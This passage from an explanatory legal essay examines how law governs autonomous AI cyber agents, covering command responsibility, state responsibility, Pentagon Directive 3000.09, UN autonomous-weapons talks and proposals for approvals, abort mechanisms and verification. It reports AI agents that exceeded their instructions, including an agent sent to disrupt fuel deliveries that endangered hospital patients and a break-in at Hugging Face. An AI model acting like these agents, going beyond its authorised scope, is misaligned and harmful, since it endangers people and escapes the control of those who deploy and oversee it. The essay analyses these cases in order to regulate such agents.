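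Convicting the commander is much harder. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) notes that a commander who launches such a weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime under the ordinary rules. But when the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, prosecutors can't show that the commander intended the crime or knew it would happen. Recklessness is not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

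Buchan and Tsagourias propose using command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Prosecutors must show that the commander had authority over the subordinate, that the subordinate committed or was about to commit a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat the weapon as the subordinate because, like a soldier, it makes some of its own decisions within a system of training, orders and supervision. The commander controls it by technical rather than personal means.

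This fits badly with Haataja's account, which treats the agent as a tool, because a tool has no superior officer. It also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian has committed one, but courts do not recognise criminal intent in software. Nor can anyone punish an agent. A court might accept fixing or withdrawing the agent as the equivalent of punishment, but that would extend the present rule considerably.

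The proposal still sets the right test for commanders, which is how they responded to a danger they should have known about. After the 2026 attacks by agents under test, a commander could hardly claim that nobody expects an agent to exceed its instructions. If courts refuse to treat a weapon as a subordinate, legislators could achieve much the same result by making it a crime to deploy such a weapon recklessly.

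The law of armed conflict generally does not apply when a private developer's agent attacks without orders outside an armed conflict. Such an attack also doesn't count as an act of a state unless that state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The fact that OpenAI is an American company therefore did not by itself make the United States responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

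A government may still have a duty to act if it knows that someone is using its territory to harm another state. Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and states disagree about how far it binds them in cyberspace. Suppose an American company's AI agents were attacking Australian government systems, and the US government knew but did nothing. Australia could complain about that inaction, even though it could not blame the US government for the attacks themselves.

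Criminal law is also hard to apply to developers, because computer-crime offences usually require a person to have gained access knowingly or on purpose. A victim could bring a civil claim without proving this, by arguing that the developer was careless in testing, supervising or containing the agent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test another argument, that the company's conduct is a public nuisance.

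### Do the existing rules suffice?

The main disagreement among lawyers is smaller than it appears. Schmitt argues that autonomy has little bearing on how the sovereignty and non-intervention rules apply. In his view it only makes the consequences harder to predict, which he regards as a factual problem and not a legal one. Haataja agrees that the core legal issues are not new, but stresses that autonomy makes breaches more likely, especially when the software uses AI. The sceptics who doubt that such systems can comply are writing mainly about other rules, those on self-defence and wartime attacks, which require someone to decide how much harm is justified.

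They could all be right about their own parts of the law. But Schmitt's distinction does little to help a wartime commander, because the duty to take precautions makes factual uncertainty a legal problem. A commander who can't tell what the agent will do has to find out, limit what it can do, or not launch it.

The legal scholar Perez would go further and treat some cyber capabilities as lethal autonomous weapons. The idea is appealing because software that chooses a hospital's life-support system as its target and shuts it down could kill people, just as a drone could. Perez thinks several limits proposed for physical weapons would be easy to apply to software too, including restrictions on tasks and types of target, automatic shut-off, and a way to abort.

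These are good limits, but lethality is a poor way to decide which software they cover. Most cyber operations steal or disrupt, and an agent's effects can change while it runs. In the hospital case, the operators sent the agent to disrupt fuel deliveries, but it endangered patients. It would be safer to apply the limits to any agent that can reach systems people depend on to stay alive.

### Which weapons rules cover software

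The general law of armed conflict covers cyber weapons, but most rules written specifically for autonomous weapons do not. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) write in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that diplomats discussing autonomous weapons "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, while those discussing cyber operations said little about autonomy.

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 text covers lethal and non-lethal force, including non-kinetic force, but excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". According to Liivoja and Väljataga, the drafters of the original directive left cyber out because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated.

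Cyber operators must still follow the laws of war despite the exclusion, but the directive's own safeguards, such as the approval that many new autonomous weapons need from top Pentagon officials, do not apply to them. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) describes the requirement that commanders and operators use autonomous weapons with appropriate care. The exclusion exempts cyber operators from this requirement too.

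In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a new policy on AI in national security. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* explains that the memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update fell in September. No revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the directive's cyber exclusion survives.

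Other Pentagon guidance anticipates more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines without supplying them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

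Diplomats have made slow progress on physical weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, nearly 130 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The agreement settled one of the longest disputes in the talks, and the text went to a review conference in Geneva in November.

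Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an agreement.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. For now, autonomous weapons remain subject to existing humanitarian law but have no protocol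 of their own (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Even a binding protocol might not cover cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on "sensor processing". This definition fits a drone with a camera, but lawyers could dispute whether an agent scanning a network is using a sensor. The wording matters because the ICRC wants the treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. If that ban extended to software, it could rule out many agents that write their own exploits.

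### New limits, and the problem of checking them

Some proposals would limit autonomous cyber weapons without waiting for a general treaty. One would require a minister or top commander to approve the release of any agent that can write its own attack code or spread by itself. The United States could do much of this by removing the cyber exclusion from Directive 3000.09. But a single approval before launch would not have protected the hospital, because the agent chose the harmful exploit after launch. The approval would need to name the networks the agent may enter, expire after a set time, and lapse if the agent changes its method.

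Another proposal is to keep these agents away from nuclear command systems. Rival states share an interest in this because of the risk of an accidental nuclear crisis. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover hacking the systems that carry the order. An agent would also have to recognise those systems to avoid them, and states are unlikely to give their rivals a list.

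Governments could also require the AI developers and cloud companies that attackers rely on to check who their customers are, keep records of what agents do, report serious incidents and cut off an attacking agent quickly. These duties would work best against criminals and badly supervised tests, but would do little to stop a military that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

Verification has been the main obstacle to agreements between states. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but counting copies of a program is pointless when the owner can make another in seconds. The same agent may also be used both to test its own side's defences and to attack a rival. Dubber and Lazar warn that showing inspectors how an agent works could reveal the secret software flaws it exploits. The owner could also connect the agent to a better model as soon as the inspectors left.

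A ban on attacking particular targets is easier to check than a ban on owning particular software, because the victim may notice a violation. The victim would still have to work out who was responsible, and might not want to reveal how it knew.

Digital fingerprints might help an honest government prove that it did not order an attack carried out by one of its AI agents. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. A state could deposit the fingerprints of its agents and their instructions with a neutral body. If one of the agents later shut down a hospital, the state could show the files to investigators, who would check them against the fingerprints. A match would not prove that the state had no other, unregistered agents.
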